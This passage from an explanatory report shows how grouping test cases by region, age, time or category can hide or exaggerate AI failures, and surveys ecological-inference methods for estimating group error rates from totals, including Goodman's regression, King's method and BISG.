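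*The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science* (Lee, Rogers and Soifer, 2025) reports similar instability in the 2020 American election. The correlation between population density and the Democratic vote was close to −1 across Idaho's congressional districts and close to 1 across Minnesota's. The Idaho figure means little, because the state has only two districts and two points always lie on a straight line. But any correlation is fragile when it is computed from few units. An auditor who checks whether a lending model makes more mistakes in poorer regions is computing a correlation of this kind. With six regions, the result may depend more on where the boundaries are drawn than on the model.

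### What merging discards

Error rates are simpler than correlations, and one identity explains most of what happens to them. Suppose someone merges districts of equal size into zones. Write $e_{ij}$ for the error rate of district $i$ in zone $j$, $\bar e_j$ for the average of zone $j$, $n_j$ for its number of districts, and $\bar e$ for the overall average. Then

$$\sum_j \sum_i (e_{ij}-\bar e)^2 \;=\; \sum_j n_j(\bar e_j-\bar e)^2 \;+\; \sum_j \sum_i (e_{ij}-\bar e_j)^2 .$$

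The left side measures the total variation among districts. The right side splits it into the variation *between* zones (the first term) and the variation *within* them (the second). There is no cross term because the deviations of a zone's districts from their own average add up to zero. Merging districts into zones leaves the total variation unchanged, but publishing only the zone averages shows readers only the between-zone part. The within-zone part can't be recovered from those averages.

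Take 100 equal districts. A system errs on 50% of cases in ten of them and on 4% in the other ninety, so its national error rate is 8.6%. An agency reports the results for ten zones of ten districts each. A zone with $k$ failing districts then has an error rate of $4 + 4.6k$ percent:

| Location of the ten failing districts | Highest zone | Lowest zone | Variation that remains visible |
|---|---|---|---|
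| All in one zone | 50% | 4% | 100% |
| Five in each of two zones | 27% | 4% | 44% |
| One in each zone | 8.6% | 8.6% | 0% |

Every map in the table has ten zones and the same national rate, so the maps differ only because of where the zone boundaries are drawn. Suppose a regulator investigates any zone with a rate above 20%. If one zone contains all the failing districts, she investigates exactly those districts. If two zones share them, she also investigates ten districts where the system works well. If every zone has one, she investigates none. Assigning districts to zones at random would usually put two or three failing districts in the worst zone, giving it a rate of about 13% or 18%, both below her threshold.

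The scale effect appears when the zones grow. If the failing districts stay together, the worst zone's figure is 27% with 20 districts per zone, 13.2% with 50, and 8.6% when the whole country is one zone.

How fast the variation disappears depends on whether similar districts lie next to each other. Lee, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Uncertainty in the effects of the modifiable areal unit problem* (2019), using an artificial map of 1,024 squares. They arranged the squares' values in nine patterns, from extreme clustering of high and low values to a checkerboard where neighbors differ as much as possible. They then merged the squares into zones at ten levels, from 896 zones down to 16, and drew 1,000 random maps at each level.

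As the zones grew, the mean over zones hardly changed but the variance fell steeply, and it fell faster when neighboring squares were dissimilar. When clustering was extreme, however, much of the variance remained even in large zones, and both the mean and the variance differed more from one map to another.

In AI evaluation, a stable overall score is no evidence that the choice of groups was harmless. If the score weights every case equally, redrawing the groups cannot change it, but may erase the gap between the best and worst groups. Grouping cases by ordinary regions is also more likely to reveal a failure that covers one compact area than one scattered over many small places, such as single clinics or villages.

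An unweighted average over zones can change when the boundaries are redrawn, because it gives small and large zones equal weight. Wong calculated that non-white residents made up 69.2% of Washington, D.C., but the average share was 71.8% over 433 census block groups, 72.4% over 188 larger census tracts, and 56.1% over 27 zip codes. An AI developer who averages scores equally over groups will probably see similar shifts when the groups change.

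### Weather forecasts for 231 territories

AI weather models are a good test of these effects because they make forecasts for the entire globe and researchers can check them everywhere. Developers usually publish an error averaged over the whole Earth. *SAFE* (Masi and Balestriero, 2025) instead scored six models by territory (usually a country), world subregion, the country's income class, and land versus water. The forecasts started every 12 hours during 2020 and ran from 12 hours to ten days ahead. They covered the temperature roughly 1.5 kilometers up and a measure of pressure patterns higher in the atmosphere.

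For each group they calculated the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared miss, and then took the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest errors. For temperature ten days ahead, the gaps in degrees Celsius were:

| Model | 231 territories | 23 subregions | 4 income classes | Land and water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 4.51 | 4.08 | 2.06 | 0.12 |
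| Keisler | 4.71 | 4.32 | 2.06 | 0.13 |
| Pangu-Weather | 4.49 | 4.08 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Spherical CNN | 4.97 | 4.26 | 2.12 | 0.05 |
| FuXi | 3.91 | 3.53 | 1.60 | 0.04 |
| NeuralGCM | 4.64 | 4.17 | 2.07 | 0.07 |

In every model, the gap shrinks as the number of groups falls. To check whether a few unusual territories caused the gaps, Masi and Balestriero removed outliers and repeated the analysis. The gaps became slightly smaller but still grew with forecast lead time in the same way.

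Averaging alone can explain the shrinkage, though, even without outliers. A subregion's average squared error is an average over its territories, so it must lie between the lowest and highest territory averages. Merging territories can therefore only narrow the largest gap or leave it unchanged (this is slightly inexact because cells on borders count toward every territory they touch). Reporting GraphCast's errors by income class instead of territory would cut the gap by more than half without improving any forecasts.

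The choice of unit also changes which model looks the most even. For temperature 12 hours ahead, NeuralGCM has the smallest gap between territories and between income classes, GraphCast has the smallest between subregions, and Spherical CNN has the smallest between land and water but the second-largest between territories. For forecasts of about a week or more, FuXi is the most even model across territories, subregions and income classes. Masi and Balestriero conclude that this is true for every kind of unit, but at ten days Pangu-Weather's temperature forecasts are more even between land and water than FuXi's.

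The result also depends on which lead times are grouped together. At 12 hours, four of the six models made their largest errors in low-income territories, with one negligible exception. By 48 hours the order had reversed in all six. Errors now rose with income, and this gap widened at longer lead times. The difference in temperature error between income classes was less than a tenth of a degree at 12 hours and 1.6 to 2.1 degrees at ten days, so an average over all lead times would hide the early disadvantage of low-income territories.

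Some of SAFE's boundaries are also coarser than they look. The forecasts come on a grid with cells 1.5 degrees wide, about 170 kilometers at the equator. Vatican City appears as a separate territory, but its score comes from grid cells that also count toward Italy's. Masi and Balestriero preferred this double counting to leaving many tiny territories without a score. Earlier regional breakdowns had worse gaps in coverage. One standard set of regions left out many populated areas, including much of East Africa, Brazil and California.

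### A small example with 52 people

Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues (2026) constructed a small example in *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns*. A model gives 28 of 52 people (54%) a negative decision, such as a refused loan, but in one small area of the map the rate is 90%. Dividing the map into two halves groups that area with many other people, and the rate in that half is 57%, close to the overall rate. Dividing the map in the same direction into four strips makes one strip fit the area closely, and the high rate appears. Four strips in the other direction split the area, and the high rate no longer shows.

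Going from two cells to four reveals the problem (a scale effect), and turning the strips hides it again (a zoning effect). The example counts refusals, and even a perfect record of who was refused doesn't show an auditor who should have been accepted. The arithmetic would be the same if the example counted wrong classifications instead.

The result here depended on whether a boundary happened to follow the edge of the problem area, which nobody knows in advance. Finer units would not have been enough, since both sets of strips had four cells. Lettich and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by merging an area with bad results into neighboring areas with good ones. They consider even one published audit method vulnerable to this, although its developers describe it as resistant to the modifiable areal unit problem (MAUP).

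### Languages, ages, benchmark categories and dates

The variance identity has no spatial terms, so it holds for any categories. Merging two dialects into one language discards the difference between them, just as merging two districts does. The rest of the analogy between geographic areas and other groups fits some units better than others.

Age is the attribute most like a map, because its group boundaries can be placed anywhere. Suppose a diagnostic system errs on 30% of patients aged 60 to 69 and 5% of everyone else, with equally many patients at every age. Ten-year bands starting at 60 produce one group with a 30% error rate, while bands starting at 55 produce two groups with error rates of 17.5%. Both are normal ways to divide patients, but a reader who saw only the second set of results would probably infer a mild decline in accuracy in late middle age.

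Evaluators can also group cases by time, and the measured error then depends on the length of the period. If a service fails completely for one day and has a 2% error rate on every other day, its error is 16% for that week and 5.3% for a 30-day month. Shorter periods make an outage like this easier to detect, but they help much less when a system fails every night between two and four, because the daily totals all look alike. To find that failure, the evaluator has to group cases by hour of the day, combining cases from different dates.

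Evaluators can group the same benchmark prompts in different ways because prompts, unlike districts on a map, have no natural neighbors. In the safety tests in ten languages, the evaluators made jailbreaks a separate category, but they could have filed each one under the harm it was meant to elicit, such as crime or a breach of privacy. Suppose they had, and jailbreaks were equally common in every category. A model that handled only half of the jailbreaks acceptably, but nearly all other prompts, would then get about the same middling score in each category, as in the example of the map with one failing district in each zone. The model would look somewhat weak everywhere, even though it is strong on ordinary requests and weak against jailbreaks.

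An evaluator also has far more freedom in drawing groups when the items have no natural neighbors. There are 36 ways to divide ten consecutive months into three unbroken periods, but 9,330 ways to sort ten dialects into three groups. Zones made of neighboring districts offer some protection against hiding a local failure, because places near each other tend to be similar. Groups of dialects or exam subjects offer that protection only if their members are similar, and the evaluator must first decide what counts as similar. Linguists may group dialects by their history, but a speech recognizer may do poorly on two historically unrelated dialects for the same reason.

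Other units are harder to redraw than districts. A hospital has its own legal identity, staff and equipment, so an evaluator cannot sensibly reassign half its patients to another hospital. In *Position*, Saxena, Horn and colleagues (2024) note that income has accepted thresholds, such as tax brackets, which geographic space mostly lacks. An accepted boundary makes manipulation harder. But tax authorities didn't choose their brackets to reveal AI failures, and a failure can span two tax brackets as easily as two districts.

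AI evaluators have an advantage over geographers, who often receive only totals for each area and must use boundaries someone else drew. The developer of an AI system usually has the label of every test case, and can regroup the cases in minutes if she has also recorded where each one came from.

### Choosing flattering groups

That ability to regroup also makes it easier to choose groups that hide a failure. Altaweel, in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem and GIS*, quotes Openshaw's 1984 complaint that geographic units are "subject to the whims and fancies" of whoever does the aggregating. Better software then gave more people the choice of units. *Re-engineering 1991 census geography* warned that analysts who once had little choice of zones could now choose their own. *Designing Zoning Systems for representation of socio-economic data* observed that the same data could produce an almost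 unlimited number of maps, many of them showing different patterns.

Saxena and colleagues give gerrymandering as a familiar example of the MAUP. A party that draws electoral districts can split its opponents' voters among many districts so that they win none. A vendor could similarly split failures among regions. Suppose a contract requires an error rate below 10% in each of ten regions. In the 100-district example, the vendor breaks the contract if one region contains all the failing districts, but meets it if each region contains one. Requiring each region to be connected limits this but does not prevent it, because narrow regions can meet in the middle of a bad area like slices of a pie.

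An analyst's choice of group boundaries can mislead readers unintentionally. She may try age bands of five, ten and twenty years, and publish the twenty-year bands because they give the clearest chart. If that chart is clear because the wide bands average away a peak, the effect on readers is the same as if she had hidden the peak deliberately.

### Using many sets of boundaries

Wong advised repeating the analysis with several sets of units and reporting the range of results. Saxena and colleagues recommend the same for AI, because a system can look fair by census tract and unfair by zip code. An evaluator who has all the labels needs little more than computing time to do this.

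Xie and colleagues turned the idea into a single score in 2022. They divided the map at random many times, measured how much a classifier's performance varied among the cells each time, and averaged the results, so that the score wouldn't depend on any single map. But averaging over maps can also hide local failures. In the 100-district example, the gaps between the highest and lowest zones are 46, 23 and 0 points on the three maps. The average of 23 doesn't show that one map isolates districts with a 50% error. Lettich and colleagues add that the score is sensitive to an uneven distribution of labeled cases.

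Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) object in *GEOBS* that the score is hard to interpret because it mixes different kinds of geographic unevenness. They separate these kinds by cutting the area around a point into squares, concentric rings or pie-shaped sectors, and measuring how far the results in the pieces differ from those in the whole area. This helps diagnose a failure, since a model that does worse toward the coast should score badly on sectors. But it doesn't settle which model is most even. Of five models that estimated population density, one had the best score for squares and rings, another for sectors, and a third for the average over random maps.

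The *GEOBS* scores also leave out the worst kind of localized failure, a place where the system always fails. To keep the calculation stable, Wang, Wu and colleagues excluded every area in which a model got all of the cases right or all of them wrong. Anyone who uses these scores should separately list the areas where the model always fails.

An auditor can also compare several maps side by side instead of averaging them. Lettich and colleagues tested this on artificial data with two planted hotspots, each made of two separate regions, using a scan statistic to judge which cells differed from the rest by more than chance. They found two broad areas with squares of 800 and 1,000 meters, and a third when they added 600-meter squares. Much smaller squares then narrowed down the locations. Large cells were better for finding the people affected and small cells for finding the places, so an auditor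 has reason to use both.

Lee, Rogers and Soifer ran the same regression on simulated data with many pairs of maps. In one setting, the two maps led to different conclusions in nearly a third of the pairs. All of those disagreements concerned statistical significance, so they are less dramatic than a reversal. But they show that agreement between two maps proves little when dozens of other maps would have been equally reasonable. Agreement is stronger evidence when only two or three maps make sense.

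### Matching the groups to decisions, and fixing them early

Lee, Rogers and Soifer therefore prefer to narrow the choice of unit by reasoning about the subject itself. Their example is research on homicide in Mexico. If a theory says that violence depends on which party runs the municipality, the municipality is the right unit and results for other units are irrelevant. When a theory doesn't point to a unit, as with gangs that compete for territory, they suggest looking for evidence about how the cause works. If influence over the local police is crucial to that competition, for instance, the municipality is again a reasonable choice. Where several units remain plausible, they suggest checking the results with more than one.

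In AI evaluation, the decision that the results will inform can also determine where to draw the group boundaries. If each hospital chooses its own alarm threshold, each hospital needs its own results. If a health service sets one threshold for the whole country, breakdowns by age or stage of disease may be more useful. Basing the boundaries on a decision makes them less arbitrary and gives outsiders a reason they can challenge. But the resulting groups can still hide failures. A hospital is a sensible unit for a purchasing decision, but its average can hide a ward where the system never works. Different people also make different decisions, so one evaluation may need several breakdowns.

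Fixing the groups before anyone sees the scores makes it harder to choose boundaries that flatter the system. It would stop the vendor in the contract example, provided that the buyer has a say in the boundaries and the vendor doesn't already know where its system fails. But evaluators cannot plan for failures they haven't imagined. A sensible compromise is to publish the results for every planned group and add any later discoveries under a separate heading. Readers can then tell which gaps the evaluators set out to measure and which they found by searching, since gaps found by searching are more likely to be due to chance.

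These remedies work best together because they solve different problems. Choosing groups in advance limits manipulation, basing them on the decisions at hand makes the results useful, and trying other boundaries can reveal failures that the first two miss. All three require detailed records of each test case from the start. For example, an evaluator can later group cases by district or region if they stored postcodes, but not if they stored only countries.

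### Do finer groups just add noise?

The usual objection to smaller groups is that each one has fewer labels. Suppose a system has a true error rate of 4% in each of 100 districts, and an evaluator has ten labeled cases from each. Some districts will show no errors and the worst will almost certainly show an error rate of 20% or more, a gap of at least 20 points due entirely to chance. Lee, Rogers and Soifer also warn that smaller units are not automatically more valid, partly because they introduce artificial variation and partly because mistakes about people's locations matter more. Wang, Wu and colleagues required at least 100 cases in each area they scored.

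The objection has much less force against severe failures. In the earlier example, the system had a 50% error rate in ten districts and 4% in the other ninety. If an evaluator has ten labels from each district and flags every district with three or more errors, she can expect to catch nine or ten of the failing districts and to flag, on average, about one good district for every two evaluations. If the failing districts had an 8% error rate, the same rule would usually catch none of them, and most of its flags would be false. Statistical methods that borrow information from other groups can reduce the noise, but a thousand labels spread over 100 districts will not reliably separate 8% from 4%. That many labels is enough to find the districts where the system fails badly, but the same figures should not be used to rank the rest.

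## Can a group's results be inferred from totals?

An evaluator can regroup cases only if someone recorded which group each case belongs to, and often nobody did. A hospital chain may know how many scans its software misread at each site and what share of each site's patients are Black, but have no file that links misread scans to patients' race. Estimating each group's error rate from these site-level figures is a problem of ecological inference, where "ecological" means that the data describe areas or other collections of people.

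### Robinson's correlations

Checking whether places with more members of a group also have more errors can be a badly misleading way to infer the group's results. Robinson showed this in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), using the 1930 American census. Across the nine large divisions of the country, the correlation between the percentage of residents who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate was 0.946. Across individuals, it was only 0.203. About 16% of Black people and 3% of white people were illiterate, so the divisions gave the right direction but greatly exaggerated the strength of the relationship.

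For immigrants, the correlation across regions even had the wrong sign. About 10% of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3% of native-born people, and the correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate was 0.118 across individuals. It was −0.619 across the nine divisions and −0.526 across the 48 states. Immigrants were more often illiterate, but they lived mostly in parts of the country where illiteracy was low. The same thing could happen with a speech recognizer. If Swahili speakers live mainly in cities with good phone connections, error rates may be lowest where the most Swahili speakers live, even if the system misunderstands them more often than it does their neighbors.

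The *ecological fallacy* is treating a pattern among areas as a fact about individuals. Robinson traced it to what totals leave out. New England had 76,000 Black residents aged ten or over and 244,000 illiterate residents. Those totals are consistent with any number of illiterate Black residents from zero to 76,000, and the census counted 4,000. The correlation across individuals depends on that count, while the correlation across areas depends only on the totals, so the two need not be similar.

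S. V. Subramanian called Robinson's arithmetic "flawless", according to Harvard Medical School, but he and his coauthors objected to the lesson many researchers drew from it, that only data on individuals matter. In *Revisiting Robinson* (2009), Subramanian, Jones and colleagues reanalyzed illiteracy in the same census with a model that included each person's race and birthplace and whether the state had Jim Crow laws segregating its schools. The mix of people in each state did not explain the large differences in illiteracy between states. When the model allowed for those differences, the link between illiteracy and a person's race or birthplace weakened considerably. Illiteracy was strongly associated with the segregation laws, most of all among Black people.

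Subramanian and colleagues call neglecting such context the *individualistic fallacy*. An auditor who knew every patient's race but not their hospital could commit it by blaming race for errors caused by one hospital's old scanner. Ideally, then, the records should include both group and place.

### What one total allows

Suppose a district has only two groups, A and B. Write $x$ for A's share of the cases, $a$ and $b$ for the two groups' error rates, and $E$ for the district's total error rate. Then

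$$E = x\,a + (1-x)\,b .$$

This is the identity from the first section, applied to one district. It is one equation with two unknowns, so many pairs of error rates fit the same total. The share has to be A's share of the cases, because census figures for residents would give the wrong share if one group uses the system more than the other.

The total does rule out some pairs, because $b$ must lie between 0 and 1. Solving for $a$ gives $a = (E-(1-x)b)/x$, which is largest when B has no errors and smallest when B has nothing but errors. Therefore

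$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{E-(1-x)}{x}\right) \;\le\; a \;\le\; \min\left(1,\ \frac{E}{x}\right).$$

Duncan and Davis published these limits in 1953. The upper limit is the ceiling derived in the first section. The lower limit applies when there are more errors in total than there are cases in B.

If a district's overall error rate is 10% and group A makes up 20% of the district, A's error rate can be anything from 0 to 50%. If the overall rate is 30% and A makes up 90%, A's rate must be between 22% and 33%, but the rate for group B, the other 10%, could still be anything from 0 to 100%. The limits are useful mainly for a group that makes up most of a district.

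The lower limit is above zero only if the district's error rate exceeds B's share of the cases. For a system with 5% errors, A would have to make up more than 95% of the district. Most systems in use have low error rates, so totals can seldom prove that a group fares badly. They are better at proving that a group fares well, especially when there are several districts. Take two districts with 1,000 cases each:

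| District | Cases from A | Errors, both groups | Most errors A could have |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 | 20 | 20 |
| Second | 20 | 180 | 20 |
| **Both** | **520** | **200** | **40** |

Based on the combined totals alone, A could have all 200 errors, an error rate of 38%. The separate totals show that A has at most 40, a rate of 7.7%.

### Fitting a line through the districts

To get a single estimate instead of a range, an auditor has to assume something about how districts resemble each other. Goodman's regression, from the 1950s, assumes that the groups' error rates do not vary with A's share. The identity can be rearranged as

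$$E = b + (a-b)\,x ,$$

so if $a$ and $b$ are the same everywhere, plotting each district's error rate against A's share gives a straight line. Its height at a share of 0 is B's error rate, and its height at a share of 100% is A's.

Suppose group A makes up 10% of one district, which has a 5% error rate, and 50% of another, which has a 13% error rate. The error rate rises by 8 points as A's share rises by 40, or 0.2 points for each point of share. Extending this trend to shares of 0% and 100% gives error rates of 3% for group B and 23% for group A, a gap of 20 points.

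But the same totals would arise if both groups had the same error rate within each district, 5% in the first and 13% in the second. This could happen if clinics with many patients from A had older scanners. If the districts are equally large, A's overall error rate is then 11.7% and B's is 7.9%, because more of A's cases come from the worse district. This 3.8-point gap would disappear if the second district got better scanners. Statisticians call the assumption that groups in the same district have the same error rate the *neighborhood model*.

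Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025) show in *Monotone Ecological Inference* that the neighborhood model's gap always equals the regression's gap multiplied by the fraction of the variance in group membership that lies between districts. Here that fraction is 0.04/0.21, or about 0.19, so the regression's gap of 20 corresponds to a neighborhood model gap of 3.8.

They also propose a weaker assumption that is often easier to defend, which is that any difference between A and B within a district runs in the same direction as the effect of living where A is numerous. Under this assumption, the true gap in the example is between 3.8 and 20 points, with A worse off. The totals alone allow anything from 30 points against A to 13 points against B.

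Elzayn and colleagues applied this to Covid-19 vaccination and political party in American counties. They had about a million individual health records linked to voter registration. The records were not representative enough to give the national rates, but they did show the direction of both effects. Republicans were less likely to be vaccinated than Democrats in the same county, and members of either party were less likely to be vaccinated in more Republican counties. Under the weaker assumption, the county totals put the vaccination rate between 61% and 81% for Democrats and between 33% and 56% for Republicans. The range for the gap between the parties was about 67% narrower than the totals alone allowed, and it no longer included zero.

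Goodman's regression can produce badly wrong estimates when its assumption fails. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, give the example of George Wallace, who ran for president in 1968 on a segregationist platform. In North Carolina he did best in counties with many Black residents, so the regression line implies that Black people were more likely than others to vote for him. In a survey of the former Confederate states, 0.3% of Black voters reported voting for him. This happened because white support for Wallace was higher where more Black people lived. In South Carolina the line sloped the other way, and the estimate was sensible.

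King (1996), in *Why context should not count*, notes that anyone can check whether the group rates are constant across districts. The identity has no error term, so if any district lies off the line, the rates must differ between districts. Almost all real data fail this check. The regression can still work, because it only requires that the groups' *average* rates be unrelated to their share of a district and to the district's size. Totals can't confirm that this condition holds, but they can cast doubt on it if the regression's estimate falls outside the Duncan–Davis limits.

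### King's method and a test with known answers

In 1997 King combined the limits with a statistical model. For each district, the pairs of error rates that fit its total form a line segment. King assumed that the true pairs for all districts come from one bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0 and 100%. He estimated that distribution from all the segments together, then used it to find the most plausible part of each district's segment. In the district with a 30% error rate and a 90% share, for example, the estimate for A must fall between 22% and 33%. Unlike Goodman's regression, the method never produces negative rates, and it gives an estimate for every district.

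Kuriwaki and McCartan conclude that the model still relies on Goodman's assumption, because it draws every district's rates from the same distribution whatever A's share is. The model also cannot determine the rates in a single district. How it divides an unusually high total between A and B depends on its assumption about how their rates vary together, and data from more districts would not settle that.

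Kuriwaki and McCartan tested these methods on North Carolina's voter file, which lists the race and party of 5.1 million people. They added up the records by precinct, estimated party registration by race from the totals, and compared the estimates with the actual figures. In the file, 19.5% of white voters and 73.8% of Black voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 54 points. King's method estimated a gap of 72 points because its figure was 6 points too low for white voters and 12 too high for Black voters. Every method they tried exaggerated the gap, partly because Black voters in heavily Black precincts were more likely to be registered Democrats than Black voters elsewhere, and those precincts have the most influence on where the line ends.

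In another test, the methods tended to err in the opposite direction, underestimating how many people voted for different parties for president and for Congress. In part of one Wisconsin district, 16% of Biden voters chose the Republican for Congress, but the regression line gave 9%. The line also implied that 102% of Trump voters chose the Republican. Because the direction of the error varies between tests, an auditor can't apply a standard correction to estimates from totals.

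The usual remedy is to compare districts that are alike in other ways. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) explains when this works and offers an estimator that does not assume a particular shape for the effect of the other variables. In North Carolina, adjusting for education, income, age, population density and distance to a city or university reduced the error in the Black–white gap by 6 points. But adjustment also leaves less information for the estimate. If nearly every hospital with many patients from A has old scanners, few comparisons remain between hospitals that have the same scanners but different shares of patients from A.

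Results for small groups are especially difficult to infer from totals. No precinct in North Carolina was more than 27% Hispanic, so any estimate for Hispanic voters had to be extrapolated from that range to 100%. Goodman's regression underestimated the Democratic share among them, and King's method overestimated it. An AI auditor would face the same problem with a language group that makes up a few percent of users in every region.

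### Inferring group membership from names and addresses

Some auditors have a record of each person's outcome, name and address, and lack only the group. American lenders are in this position because they generally may not ask for an applicant's race except on mortgages. The standard substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. It needs two figures for each group $k$, both of which come from census tables: the share $u_k$ of people with that surname who belong to the group, and the share $v_k$ of the group's members who live in that person's area. The method multiplies the two and divides by the total over all groups, so the probability of belonging to group 1, for example, is

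$$\frac{u_1 v_1}{u_1 v_1 + u_2 v_2 + \dots + u_K v_K} .$$

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and a person with that surname lives in an area that is home to 0.02% of all Black Americans and 0.005% of all white Americans. Multiplying the two percentages for each group gives products in the ratio 8 to 3, so the method gives a 73% probability that the person is Black.

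The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within a racial group. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, note that this is often implausible, for instance because relatives with the same surname live near each other. *STRATA* (2025), which presents another such model, cites research by Argyle and Barber that found an error rate of 15.1% among Florida voters. Minority voters in affluent neighborhoods were often misclassified as white.

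Even perfect probabilities would not solve the auditor's problem. Each combination of name and address works like a tiny district in which the auditor knows the group shares and the outcomes, but not which outcome belongs to which group. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, examined what happens when an auditor simply assigns everyone to the most probable group. In one of their examples, a lender approves these loans:

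| Neighborhood | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 49 of 70 | 24 of 30 |
| Low income | 6 of 30 | 21 of 70 |

The lender approves 55% of the advantaged group and 45% of the disadvantaged group, a gap of 10 points. An auditor who knows only each applicant's neighborhood would assign everyone in the high-income neighborhood to the advantaged group and everyone else to the disadvantaged group. The auditor would then estimate approval rates of 73% and 27%, a gap of 46 points. In a more extreme example, where the lender approves everyone with a high income and nobody else, the true gap is 40 points and the estimated gap is 100.

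Chen and colleagues propose counting each person partly in each group, in proportion to the probability that the person belongs to it. In the extreme example this gives exactly the right answer, because people in the same neighborhood have the same chance of approval whatever their group. In the table their chances differ by group, and the weighted estimate is 18 points. The method assumes that people with the same name and address have the same chance of approval whatever their group, just as the neighborhood model does for people in the same neighborhood. On real mortgage data, with race inferred only from location, weighting tended to understate the gap, while assigning people to single groups generally exaggerated it, by an amount that depended strongly on the probability required for an assignment.

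American regulators used BISG in a case against the car lender Ally Bank that ended in a $98 million settlement in 2013, and critics questioned whether the estimates were reliable enough. Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York are now considering similar methods. Xin and colleagues studied regressions that treat inferred race as actual race. Each inferred group includes people from other groups, so its estimated effect combines the effects for several groups. This mixing alone pulls minority groups' results toward the majority's. In data on North Carolina voters and car insurance premiums, inference errors were also related to local income and to the premiums themselves, so the estimated gaps could be too large or too small.

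Newer methods reduce some of these problems. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a system that audits AI outputs using only the probabilities, without assigning anyone a race, but the paper also states that the independence assumption probably fails. *ℓBISG* (2026) replaces the table of surnames by race, which few places have, with short lists of names typical of each group. Its results can be used in BIRDiE, a correction by McCartan and colleagues that assumes a surname has no connection with the outcome once race, location and other recorded factors are known. That assumption could be reasonable for a scan classifier, but less so for a hiring model that takes the applicant's name as input.

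In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) argue that an auditor should report the whole range of gaps that the data allow. They assume the auditor has one dataset with names, addresses and outcomes and another with names, addresses and race. They prove that the two together almost never determine the gap, and they calculate the narrowest range certain to contain it. For the loans in the table, the range runs from 14 points in favor of the disadvantaged group to 94 points against it, so the auditor could not tell which group the lender favors. The range narrows with clues that predict group membership or the outcome more accurately, and with further assumptions.

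### Tax audits in the United States

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race or use it in choosing whom to audit. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) still estimated the audit rates of Black and other taxpayers. Their data covered about 148 million returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited some 780,000. They used first names, surnames and small census areas to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black.

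The range that Kallus and colleagues recommend was too wide to show which group the IRS audited more. Elzayn and colleagues therefore used two estimates whose errors they expected to run in opposite directions. The *probabilistic* estimate weights each taxpayer by the probability of being Black, as Chen and colleagues proposed. The *linear* estimate is the slope of a regression of audits on that probability, much like Goodman's line. Write $Y$ for whether the IRS audited a return, $B$ for whether the taxpayer is Black, $p$ for the estimated probability of being Black, and $D$ for the true gap. In a large sample, with accurate probabilities, the two estimates are

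$$D_{\text{prob}} = D - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(Y,B \mid p)]}{\mathrm{Var}(B)}, \qquad D_{\text{lin}} = D + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(Y,p \mid B)]}{\mathrm{Var}(p)} .$$

The first covariance is positive if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same estimated probability of being Black. The second is positive if, among taxpayers of the same race, the IRS audits those with a higher estimated probability more often. If both are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

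The researchers checked the signs of the two covariances by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include race. Both were positive, and they stayed positive when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the whole country. Voter records from six other states gave similar results.

The probabilistic estimate of the gap was 0.81 percentage points, with audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, and the linear estimate was 1.34 points. The IRS therefore audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, when its overall audit rate was about 0.5%. This result assumes that the signs hold nationwide, and people who register to vote may differ from those who don't. But the findings from other states make a reversal unlikely, and a separate study of people in certain tax-subsidized apartments also found a gap.

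The gap was much larger, at 1.95 to 2.89 points, among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income and middle-income workers. For everyone else, the estimates were 0.10 and 0.18 points, but the researchers could not establish the sign of the second covariance for this group. In the matched North Carolina records, the true gap among people who did not claim the credit was slightly larger than the linear estimate, so 0.18 points is not a reliable upper limit.

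An automated program selected about three-quarters of the audited returns that claimed the credit. To find out why the gap arose, the researchers used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers to simulate other ways of choosing returns. A simulated program designed to find wrongly claimed credits, the IRS program's published aim, selected Black claimants more often than others, but one designed to find the most unpaid tax in total selected them less often. The researchers needed random audits because ordinary audits show mistakes only on the returns the IRS chose to examine.

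### Which additional data would help?

The most useful addition to the totals is a sample of cases with the group recorded. The tax study used one to establish the direction of two effects and to check the estimated probabilities. Even a sample that is too small or too unusual to give the national rates can do this, if the directions are the same elsewhere.

An auditor can learn more from a random sample, and needs to grade cases from only one group, because that group's error rate and the total together determine the other's. In the district where A makes up half the cases and the total error rate is 13%, the total alone allows A's rate to be anything from 0 to 26%. Suppose the auditor identifies the group for enough randomly chosen cases to obtain 200 from A, grades those 200, and finds 40 errors. A's rate is then 20%, give or take 5.5 points, and B's is 26% minus A's, or about 6%. The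 gap between the groups is therefore roughly 3 to 25 points, a wide range that still excludes zero.

Totals for smaller areas or single sites also help, particularly where nearly everyone belongs to one group. If 98% of a clinic's patients belong to group A and the clinic's overall error rate is 12%, the error rate for A there must be between 10.2% and 12.2%. This result needs no assumptions, but it holds only for that clinic. Its group A patients may not be typical of group A, just as Black voters in North Carolina's most heavily Black precincts were not typical of Black voters in the state.

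Asking users to state their group is often the easiest way to get a sample, but those who answer may have better or worse results than those who don't. The totals offer a partial check. If the volunteers in the district above come from both groups, their error rate, weighted by the groups' true shares, should be close to 13%. If it is 8%, the system works better for them than for other users, and the auditor should not use the volunteers' results to estimate the gap between the groups.

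## How can results be estimated for groups with few test cases?

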